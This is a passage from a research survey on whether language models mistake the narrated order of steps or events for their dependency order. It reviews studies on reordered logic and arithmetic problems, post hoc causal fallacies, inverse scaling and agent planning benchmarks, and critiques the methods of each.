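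| τ | GPT-4-turbo correct | Gave up | Invented a fact | PaLM 2-L correct | Gave up | Invented a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 65.5 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| −1 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 1.0 | 30.0 |

PaLM 2-L's results are consistent with mistaking text order for dependency. Its accuracy fell steadily as the order of the rules moved towards exact reversal, where about 70% of the extra errors were invented facts. Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute these to the model applying rules in the order listed and, when the next rule's condition has not yet been proved, stating that condition as fact. This amounts to assuming that each rule follows from the one before, although the published counts do not show how many of the invented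 facts matched the condition of the next rule.

GPT-4-turbo's results look more like difficulty than misreading. It did worst and gave up most often when the rules were only partly out of order, and it never gave up when they were fully reversed. But it invented more facts whenever the rules were out of order, so some misreading may also be involved.

Text length does not explain these results. No problem exceeded 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and PaLM 2-L's accuracy barely changed when the researchers grouped the relevant rules at the beginning, middle or end of the list.

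### Arithmetic problems out of order

The same researchers built R-GSM, a set of 220 arithmetic word problems. They took school-level problems of at least five sentences and rearranged all but the last sentence without changing the answer. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the researchers searched the possible orders for one that made a model fail.

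In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. He then spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. The rewritten version mentions the loss last, and the model subtracted the 10 bills last and got 290, the answer one would get by treating the order of the sentences as the order of events.

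This is good evidence of misreading, but the wording of the rewritten text is part of the cause. It says that Thomas "lost 10 bills while getting home", without the "had" that writers normally use for an earlier event. When GPT-4-turbo failed rewritten problems that it had solved in their original form, 45% of the errors came from overlooking the order of events in this way. For the other models, the share was between 22% and 35%. Other errors occurred when a sentence relied on a number given only later. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo needed the number of fish to work out the number of gerbils, but used the number of rabbits because it had just calculated it.

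R-GSM therefore supports both explanations, with misreading causing a large minority of the errors. In those cases, the model misreads the order in which events happened. Each calculation starts from the previous result, so a mistake about which event came first also becomes a mistake about what the next step needs.

### Reordering and newer models

Later work suggests that shuffling alone has become less of a problem for strong models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" that described a line of up to 1,024 people, then asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them in the converse form, "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for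 GPT-5.

Both versions were already shuffled, so the small effect of reshuffling does not rule out that a tidy order would have been easier. The converse form swaps the order in which a sentence mentions the two people, which could trigger a position heuristic. But it also replaces "in front of" with "behind" while the question still uses "in front of", and the experiment does not separate these changes. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, it answered more than 99% of the questions correctly in both forms, for lines of up to 1,024 people. More reasoning could help with either the position heuristic or the mismatched wording, but the near-complete recovery makes a fixed assumption about order unlikely in this task.

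A tidy order can also mislead models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that clause order significantly affected accuracy on every type of logic problem tested, and that shuffling the clauses improved accuracy on one type. The proposed reason is that neighbouring clauses formed neat chains, which led models to commit too early to a wrong structure. That would be a case of misreading rather than difficulty searching the text, since scattering related clauses should not make them easier to find.

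Models differ here as well. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the arguments raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. In a sample answer, GPT-4o works through the list from top to bottom in both versions. Because the scores changed in opposite directions, neither explanation fits both models.

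The time-order experiment of Sakhawat and colleagues, in which models did worse on events narrated backwards, also tests the difficulty explanation more directly. If models mainly struggled to connect distant parts of a text, they would often get two relations right and then fail to combine them. Such errors were rare. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made errors on events two or more sentences apart, its other answers already implied the correct relation in only 4.4% of cases. Usually it had also misread the relations it needed to combine. This favours misreading as the explanation, although the figures count missing answers as errors and cover all time relations, not only reversed ones.

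A model's internal activity can also reflect the order of a text without that order misleading the model. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models number rules in 50 orders and examined their internal activity before they answered. The models that solved more of the problems also represented the different orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. In the hardest version, the correlation was no longer statistically significant once Tao allowed for model size. A change in a model's internal state with narrated order therefore does not show that the model treats that order as dependency.

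### Following the order of mention

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose a general cause for these effects in *The Curse of Verbalization*. They argue that training on human text gives models a strong habit of discussing information in the order they receive it, and that this habit is harmful when a solution needs a different order.

Their pilot study used Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows set the direction of execution. A program that starts with a left arrow jumps to the right-hand end and runs from right to left. GPT-4o had to predict the output of one-line programs that printed at most five characters, with 200 programs for each pattern of movement. It did best on programs that ran only from left to right. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a program started at the right-hand end or changed direction more than once.

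The arrows specify the order of execution, so a model that knows the language does not need to infer it from the layout. The result therefore fits added difficulty better than misreading. Showing misreading would require wrong outputs that match what the program would print if it ran from left to right, but Zhou and colleagues report only how often the outputs were correct. Programs that change direction several times also take more steps to work through, whatever their layout.

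They then rewrote mathematics problems to present the information either in the order a model solution uses it or in reverse. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did better with the solution's order. The reverse order hurt less than the solution's order helped, and in some tests models did slightly better with it than with the original order. This is evidence against misreading, because misreading should make reversal the most harmful change. The solution's order may also have helped because it reveals part of the method.

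In the main test, Zhou and colleagues gave twelve models problems that had no answer. They generated sentences that resembled school mathematics and replaced the nouns with invented words from a television cartoon, so that the models could not use knowledge of mathematics to order their responses. For 300 problems per model, they compared the order of the invented words in the problem with their order in the response. They used the normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A score of 0 means that the same words appear in the same order.

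Scores ranged from 0.43 for Mixtral-8x7B to 0.79 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Models with higher scores tended to rank higher on LMArena, a public ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.87 for coding and 0.85 for mathematics. (The published table of scores and ranks gives 0.86 for coding and 0.87 for mathematics, so the paper may have swapped the two.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, since it scored 0.56 but ranked far above Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.66.

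The measure does not isolate flexibility about order, because repeating or leaving out words also raises the score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a problem that mentions a, b and c and a response that mentions a, a, b, b, c, c, which scores 0.5 even though the order is unchanged. If the response mentioned each word four times in the original order, it would score 0.75, about the same as DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason at length tend to repeat terms and also tend to rank highly, so length could account for part of the correlation. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence does not remove this effect.

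The test also does not show whether a model mistakes text order for dependency. A person who answers a letter point by point follows its order without assuming that the second point depends on the first. The correlation shows that models with a weaker habit of following text order, or with longer and more selective answers, tend to be better at coding and mathematics. It does not directly support either explanation, though a habit of following text order would make order-following errors more likely once a model is struggling.

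### Jumping from question to question

*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) gave models an explicit order, so they did not have to infer one. Each prompt was a numbered list of 10 to 300 quiz questions, with an arrow after each question pointing to the next one to answer. The arrows went straight down the list in linear prompts, while in jumping prompts they moved ahead a fixed number of places and wrapped around at the end. With five questions and jumps of two, the model would answer questions 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The questions did not depend on each other, so the order was purely stipulated.

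The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. "Alone" means that the model received one question at a time.

| Model | Alone | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |

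The drop of up to 72% in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between single questions and jumping prompts. Much of that drop comes from putting many questions in one prompt. The effect of jumping is the difference between the last two columns, at most about 43 points.

The scoring makes failures look worse than they are. Models had to give their answers as one list, and the researchers checked it position by position, so skipping one question could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. This probably explains why gpt-oss-120b had a median accuracy of 76% on linear prompts but a mean of 55%. The instructions also told models never to analyse the task and not to second-guess themselves, which may have discouraged them from checking their place.

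Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that a bias towards sequential order often overrides the arrows. But these answers could belong to any other question on the list, not only the next one. In other failures, the models seem to have lost their place. Nearly all the correct answers in jumping prompts came within the first 20 or so questions, and on long lists models often stopped early or returned to questions they had already answered.

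A follow-up thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), strengthens the case that text order makes the task harder. It tested prompts that made the route clearer, either by supplying the full path through the questions or by making the model write the path out first. These prompts raised the share of questions that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. A model that had merely misunderstood the order should have recovered once it had the full path, but models did better with a path they had written themselves than with a supplied one in the same format. RIFT is therefore evidence that models lose track of a long stipulated order rather than that they mistake narrated order for dependency.

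### Reading an answer from shuffled reasoning

In some tasks, shuffling does almost no harm. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models reason about problems as usual, then shuffled the lines of each model's written reasoning and gave it back to that model. The model had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", so it could not reason again before answering. On competition mathematics, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78.0% with or without shuffling, GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by one point.

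Answering from shuffled reasoning is much easier than planning. The model had already put the steps in a workable order when it wrote the reasoning, before the text was shuffled. It then only had to find a whole number between 0 and 999, which usually appeared somewhere in the text. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 18 points. Shuffling the masked text lowered it by only two more points, so the model could often work out the answer from the remaining numbers, whatever their order.

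A model cannot read off a plan in this way, because the order of the steps is part of the answer. The programming problems in the same experiment, which required working code, hint at this. According to the paper, shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point in every subject, but its table shows programming scores falling by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. Shuffling all the words left OLMo's mathematics score almost unchanged but reduced its programming score from 55.9% to 0.3%.

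The mathematics result fits the difficulty explanation, since shuffling should do little harm when a task requires little looking back and forth. It is not evidence against models mistaking text order for dependency, because the model did not have to decide which line depended on which.

### Narrated order as a default

A third reason a model might follow the order of a text is that many tasks have several correct answers, and the order may simply determine which one the model gives, without making the task harder or causing a mistake.

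Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested six open models on puzzles for which they knew every solution. In one type, the model had to match five items with five values, and the clues left two, four or six correct arrangements. The models kept returning the same one. It was often the arrangement a search would reach first by trying the values in the order the puzzle listed them. When Hou and Tang reversed that order, the share of answers giving the newly predicted arrangement rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models.

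When extra clues ruled out all but one arrangement, the three main models found it in 95% to 100% of cases on average, even if they had rarely chosen it before. Hou and Tang did not test the ordering of steps, and in calendar problems the models defaulted to the earliest free time. But a task with independent steps also has several correct answers, so a plan that follows the narrated order does not by itself show that the model assumed a false dependency.

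A small change to the server task would show whether an agent is following the text order by default or has mistaken it for dependency. An agent that works on one step at a time may well leave the help page until last when told to "copy the data, switch traffic, notify customers and refresh the help page". Suppose the operator adds that the help page must be ready in 45 minutes. An agent that put the page last by default can move the 40-minute refresh to the front, but one that treats the refresh as dependent on the notice, which cannot go out before minute 75, will conclude that the deadline is impossible.

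## How models learn to read order as cause, and whether larger models do it more

Text tends to mention causes before their effects, so a language model trained to predict the next word could learn to treat order of mention as a sign of cause. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train an existing model further on new text and then check what it concludes from that text. These experiments concern causation between invented events rather than dependency between steps, and they involve no planning.

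The same experiments suggested that larger models make one version of the mistake more often. If that also held for planning, operators could not expect larger models to make fewer such mistakes.

### Training on invented events

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, asked whether a model can work out causes from other facts in its training text or only repeats causal claims it has read. Real events cannot settle this, because a model has almost certainly read that smoking causes cancer. The researchers therefore used 100 invented events with names such as "event67", in four steps:

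1. They drew a hidden causal graph over the events, with an arrow from each cause to each direct effect and no loops.
2. They fixed a time order that fitted the graph. Every cause came before its effects, but it also came before many events it had nothing to do with.
3. They generated 40,000 short passages that stated only which event came first, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, on 36,000 of these passages. The passages never mentioned causes.
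4. They tested the model on pairs of events that the hidden graph joined directly. For each pair, the options were that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that neither causes the other.

The researchers inferred the model's choices from probabilities rather than from written answers. For each statement, they measured the probability the model assigned to the last event number, given the words before it, and took the most probable statement as the model's choice. The published percentages for these pairs are all multiples of 1/108, so the test evidently covered 108 pairs.

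A sentence can mention the earlier event first ("X preceded Y") or last ("Y followed X"). Joshi and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on the first kind of sentence and another only on the second. They then worded the causal statements both ways. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each copy picked the true cause.

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
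|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59 | 1.85 |
| "Y followed X" | 0 | 100 |

Each copy picked the true cause only when the test statement mentioned the events in the same order as the training sentences. After training on "X preceded Y", the model accepted "X causes Y" but also preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X". The active and passive test wordings mean the same thing, so a model that had learned the time relation should have answered them alike.

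Checks by Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model had mainly learned which event number tends to follow which in a sentence. This is narrower than their own explanation, the position heuristic, in which the model infers that the event mentioned first is the cause. When the test mixed both orders of mention within each option, the model trained on "X preceded Y" chose X as the cause in only 23.14% of cases, less than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The effect of order was just as strong for statements unrelated to causes, such as "X is related to Y". The scoring method looked only at the last event number, so it rewarded learning these number sequences, and it is less clear that the model had learned anything about causes.

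### Reversed sentences and larger models

Joshi and colleagues weakened the heuristic by replacing 10% to 40% of the training sentences with versions that mentioned the events in the opposite order. Replacing just 10% reduced the gap between the two test wordings.

Llama 2 13B and 70B, fine-tuned on sentences with a single order of mention, also followed that order and drew no useful conclusions about causes. The heuristic therefore persisted in larger models, but this experiment does not show that it became stronger with size.

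More training made the effect stronger. After about 4,500 passages, the copy trained on "X preceded Y" scored 52.77% and 35.18% on the two wordings, a far smaller gap than after 36,000. The gap was also larger for pairs that appeared often in the training text.

Llama 2's training data is not public, so the researchers searched the Pile, a large open collection of text, to find out whether models could learn the heuristic from ordinary text. They looked for places where the cause and effect in 40 well-known causal relations appeared within 50 characters of each other. The cause came first 60.77% of the time.

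If reversing 10% of sentences weakens the heuristic, ordinary text should weaken it too, since nearly 40% of its mentions are reversed. But that figure is an average over 40 common relations, and texts may nearly always mention some relations in one order. The risk is probably greatest when a model has been trained on material in only one order, for example if a company fine-tunes it on procedures that always list the steps in the same way.

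### From "before" to "because"

Once the training sentences mentioned the events in both orders, the model made some use of the sentences' meaning. When a sentence placed X before Y in time, the model rejected the claim that Y caused X in 76.85% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Rejecting the claim is sound because an effect cannot come before its cause.

But the model also tended to commit the post hoc fallacy, concluding that X caused Y because X happened first. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it does not, the 7B model chose the causal claim in 71.29% of cases. With three options, models of all sizes chose it more often than chance, and the rate rose as size increased from 7B to 70B. Joshi and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models get larger.

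The increase is hard to interpret because every pair in the test was a real cause and effect in the hidden graph, so the answer "X causes Y" was true even though the sentences did not state it. The passages were also more likely to mention events from the same causal chain together than unrelated events, and a larger model may have been better at learning that pattern. Pairs with no causal link would have helped to distinguish this from the fallacy, but the main results do not include them for models trained on time order alone. With only 108 pairs and three model sizes, chance may also account for part of the trend.

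Joshi and colleagues then added explicit statements to the training text, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". On pairs for which the model had seen no such statement, it answered "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can correct the fallacy, but these pairs also came from the set of real causes, so the new answer was false. The earlier answer was true, but time order alone supports neither, and the test had no option for "cannot tell". The result does show that explicit statements can change a model's default, which matters if models treat every earlier step as a requirement by default.

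Another version of the model learned from counterfactual statements, which come closest to expressing a dependency because they say that Y would not have happened without X. Given the choice between a causal claim and its denial, this model chose the causal claim for only 54.62% of the pairs. In the three-way test, larger models did no better than guessing. The models therefore drew causal conclusions more readily from "before" than from "would not have happened without".

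Part of that failure may come from the wording of some passages, which a human reader could struggle with too. In these passages, the question is whether an event with "no other causes" would still happen if a named event did not, and the answer provided is yes.

### How far the fine-tuning results reach

These results cover one model family from 2023 and events with no meaning. Above all, they concern what a model learns from training text. An agent receives its operator's instructions in the prompt and can refer back to them while it reasons, whereas the fine-tuned models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

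Later work found order effects in more models when the text was in the prompt. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), some models did significantly worse when a passage mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link. Regardless of order, GPT-4o tended to say there was a causal relation, while Falcon-40B tended to say there was none.

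*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such errors to training on next-word prediction. It argues that models memorise common ways of expressing causes, so they tend to misunderstand unfamiliar passages whose word order differs from the causal order. If so, narrating events backward should cause the most errors when general knowledge offers little help, as in the earlier stories made from random events.

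### Model size and narrated order

No planning benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the order in which a task is narrated, kept the task's dependency graph fixed, and reported the results by model size. The claim that narrated order misleads larger models more than smaller ones in planning is therefore untested.

Hou and Tang's puzzle experiments come fairly close to testing whether larger models do this more, since they changed the order in which a puzzle listed its values and included two sizes each of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In one kind of puzzle, a solver could assign values to the items in name order or start with the item that had the fewest options left. Answers from the three main models, which included the smaller Qwen3 and gpt-oss, matched the fewest-options method more often than name order, by 26 to 37 percentage points. The gap was 45 points for the larger Qwen3 and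 40 for the larger gpt-oss. If anything, the larger models followed name order less closely. But they also differed from the smaller ones in design and training, and the puzzles did not involve ordering steps.

The way a study measures harm can also create an apparent effect of model size. In the quiz experiment that Reicin extended, jumping around the list instead of going straight down it lowered accuracy by about 41 points for gpt-oss-120b and 13 for gpt-oss-20b. But the larger model was more accurate under both conditions, and each model kept roughly a quarter of its accuracy. The larger model lost more points because it started with higher accuracy.

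Other comparisons give mixed results. GPT-4o reported far more spurious dependencies than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on Lal and colleagues' recipe questions when both models gave only an answer. Zhou and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's ranking and its flexibility about order.

Position can also affect which answer a model picks from a list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, in five languages. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The bias was pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters, and asking a model to reason step by step reduced it. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost none. These results are only indirect evidence against inverse scaling,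 because the position of an answer option doesn't indicate time or dependency.

*CxMP* (2026) suggests that reliance on shortcuts can rise and then fall as models grow. It tests whether models understand who does what in single sentences, including unusual ones such as "The student taught the teacher English." Mid-sized models showed the strongest signs of relying on shortcuts, such as picking the first noun, and larger models showed fewer. Versions of the same models saved during training also went from random answers to shortcuts and then to better judgements. If models learn to read sequence as cause in the same way, the increase from Llama 2 7B to 70B could reverse at larger sizes.

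### Inverse scaling beyond questions of order

Such reversals have a precedent in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. The organisers tested the tasks on several model families, some private, so that participants could not tailor a task to one family's quirks. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not simply mislabelled.

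None of the 11 tasks tests narrated order against dependency. But McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling, and the first three could apply to it:

- Strong prior: the model follows a familiar pattern from training instead of the prompt. In one task, it has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models are more likely to correct the mistake.
- Unwanted imitation: the model copies a common human error, such as a faulty logical inference.
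- Distractor task: the model performs an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, it answers a question as if the word "not" were missing.
- Misleading examples: the prompt contains correct examples that happen to suggest the wrong rule.

Reading the steps of a plan in the order given could be such a distractor task. It is much easier than working out the dependencies, and it often gives the right answer. A model might first become good at following the stated order and only later learn when to depart from it.

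Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. As model size increased, performance on six others fell and then rose, a U-shaped trend, and performance on the remaining one improved throughout. Adding one worked example to the prompt changed the trend on the four inverse-scaling tasks to U-shaped or flat.

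Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, mid-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it. They present this as speculation and did not test it. Large models can still do badly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On several tasks, the largest model was no better than the smallest, and on some even the best model was close to guessing. The trend for the post hoc fallacy in Llama 2 covers only three model sizes, so it is weak evidence about models outside that range.

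Newer evidence shows that inverse scaling still occurs, but only on a small share of tasks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models from four families. They compared smaller and larger models from the same family on individual question categories. The smaller model clearly outperformed the larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while overall accuracy mostly rose with size.

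Some of the gaps were large. On a task about fitting pieces of an image together, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 84% and a 30-billion-parameter version scored 60%. But the 30-billion-parameter version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is not larger in every sense. Chance probably explains some of the smaller leads, because only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant at the usual threshold, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues also report that 87% of the affected accuracy curves went both up and down as model size increased. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the study does not show how often reasoning would have removed the gap.

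### Longer reasoning and shorter answers

A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. This matters for agents because planning often involves long reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so increasing model size and increasing reasoning length seem to cause different errors. They then built new tasks on which longer reasoning reduced accuracy.

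In one task, models had to count the fruits held by someone with an apple and an orange, but the prompt also included irrelevant probabilities or program code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85% to 90% as it reasoned for longer about the versions with probabilities. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on versions with five distracting statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading information, but a few worked examples largely corrected this.

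The researchers also used logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, which resemble planning more closely. They gave each model the same puzzle five times without specifying how long to reason, then ranked the attempts by reasoning length. Longer attempts were less accurate for most models. But a model may reason for longer because an attempt is going badly, so this pattern does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. When the prompt set the amount of reasoning, accuracy rose with more reasoning for some models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, and showed no clear trend for others, including o3 and DeepSeek R1.

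These tasks did not vary narrated order. Longer reasoning could make order-following worse if a model keeps returning to an irrelevant remark about sequence, but this is a conjecture.

Long answers may also explain why some larger models do worse. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion on 115 of the problems, while the larger models did better on 715.

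Hakim then gave those 115 problems to seven models with instructions to answer briefly, for example in under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the small models' fell by 3.1, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 to 14.8 points. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, which is negative where the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Brief answers |
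|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |

The ranking of small and large models reversed on only two of the five benchmarks. Hakim had also chosen the problems because large models did badly on them. Many of their answers could therefore only improve, so almost any change to the prompt could have raised their scores. Comparing brief answers with answers to a neutrally reworded prompt would have tested this, but the experiment did not include such a prompt. Two of the four models in the "large" group also had fewer than 70 billion parameters. Even so, a smaller model's lead can evidently depend on how the prompt asks for the answer, so in a planning test that used only one prompt, an effect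 of the prompt could look like an effect of size.

### More errors or a different mix of errors

A larger model can make fewer errors overall while a greater share of its errors follows narrated order. Suppose two models each write 100 plans from the backward description of the server move. The smaller model gets 40 plans wrong, and 10 of these follow the order of the sentences. The larger model gets 15 wrong, and 9 of these follow it. The share rises from 25% to 60%, even though the number of such errors falls from 10 to 9.

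Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, measured such a share for logical fallacies. They tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to mislead people in ways a theory of human reasoning predicts. In one problem of the kind the theory covers, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second premise is that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, because the king matches the first possibility and they discard the other, which could still be true.

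Models that scored higher on a public ranking tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the fallacies the theory predicts for people. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.36. Models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, and this share did not vary with ranking.

If the error rate stays the same and a larger share of the errors are fallacies, the total number of fallacies should rise. Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend in that total, so even the increase in the share is not firmly established. They also point out that the correlation does not establish a cause. Stronger models may, for example, have learned from more text that contains human errors.

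The order of the premises also affected the answers. Reversing it turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, a statistically significant effect for most models. The researchers chose these problems because they expected the original order to mislead, so the result does not mean that reversing premises generally helps. It does suggest that a model's human-like errors can depend on the order in which it receives information, even when that order is logically irrelevant.

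The number of order-following errors determines how often an operator's plans fail in this way, while their share of all errors affects how easy the failures are to catch. If different models make the same mistakes, asking a second model to check the plan will help less. Hou and Tang found that pairs of models had the same default solution on 63% to 95% of the study's puzzles, although those solutions were correct. The missing benchmark would also need to test whether models produce the same wrong plans when they follow narrated order, and to report both the number of such errors and their share of all errors.

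## Agents that run independent steps one after another

An agent that assumes a spurious dependency may still get the right result and only lose time, as in the server move. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 can detect this because they have models write plans, schedule steps or call tools instead of answering questions. They show that agents often do independent steps one at a time. But none of them reports results for the same task narrated in different orders, so they give only indirect evidence that narrated order is the reason.

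### What a test must contain

A test can expose a spurious dependency only if it includes independent steps and scores either the time taken or the dependency graph itself. To trace the error to narrated order, the test must also describe the steps in an order that differs from their dependencies. Otherwise, an agent could produce a correct plan by copying the order in the text.

Most tasks in older tool-use benchmarks have no independent steps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Agent Race*, examined the reference solutions of six benchmarks and found that 55% to 100% of the tasks in each were simple chains.

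| Benchmark | Average steps per task | Share of tasks that are chains |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 1.9 | 100% |
| ToolHop | 3 or more | 100% |
| GAIA | about 5 | 100% |
| TaskBench | 1.7 | 94% |
| T-Eval | 4.8 | about 62% |
| NESTFUL | 3.4 | 55% |

The figure for GAIA is an assumption. GAIA has no structured solutions, so Kim and colleagues took the number of steps its annotators reported for 165 questions and treated each question as a chain. The other figures describe recorded solutions, which may not show every pair of steps that could have run at the same time. Chains may also be common in real use, as *AgentEval* (2026) reports that sequential and moderately branching patterns dominate the agents that companies currently run.

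A benchmark can include independent steps without testing whether agents run them in parallel. Kim and colleagues built 600 tasks in which an agent follows clues through Wikipedia and at some points has to look up two independent facts about a place, such as its elevation and the number of attractions nearby, and combine them. They scored the final answer, the pages visited and the tools used, but not the order of the lookups or the time they took. An agent that did every lookup in sequence could therefore earn full marks if it finished within the ten-minute limit.

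Newer benchmarks contain more branching. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), for example, has 132 cases with linear workflows and another 132 with forks and joins.

### Scoring a plan as a sequence and as a graph

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes WorfBench, a benchmark that tests written plans. A model receives a task and a list of possible actions, writes out the steps in order and then adds arrows between them. The 2,146 test tasks include function calls, household chores in a simulated home and how-to questions from wikiHow.

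Each plan receives two F1 scores based on the number of steps. For both, the model's steps are first matched to the reference steps by meaning. The sequence score uses the largest number of matched steps that appear in a valid order. The graph score uses the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows between them in both graphs.

In the server move, an agent that plans C→S→N→H gets a sequence score of 1 because its order is valid. But the arrow from N to H is spurious, so at most three of the four steps can have matching arrows, which gives a graph score of 0.75, ignoring the start and end markers. An agent that left out the real arrow from S to N would also score 0.75, so the graph score does not distinguish a spurious dependency from a missed one.

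GPT-4 scored 67.3% for sequences and 52.5% for graphs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview had similar gaps. These models date from 2024. A model can therefore give a reasonable sequence and still make errors in the graph, but the scores do not measure how many of those errors were spurious dependencies.

The reference graphs are also biased towards the listed order. GPT-4 wrote the arrows, and Qiao and colleagues kept a graph only if sorting it reproduced the original list of steps, with ties going to the step listed first. This check rejects any graph with an arrow from a later step to an earlier one, but allows any number of spurious arrows that point forward. People checked the test tasks afterwards, but at least one doubtful case remained.

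In the paper's main example, a user asks whether two email addresses are disposable and wants the records that identify their mail servers. The reference graph makes each record lookup wait for the disposability check on the same address, though nothing in the request suggests that the lookup needs the check's result. A plan that ran all four steps at once would get a graph score of 0.5, the same as a plan that ran them one after another.

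### Recovering dependencies from descriptions

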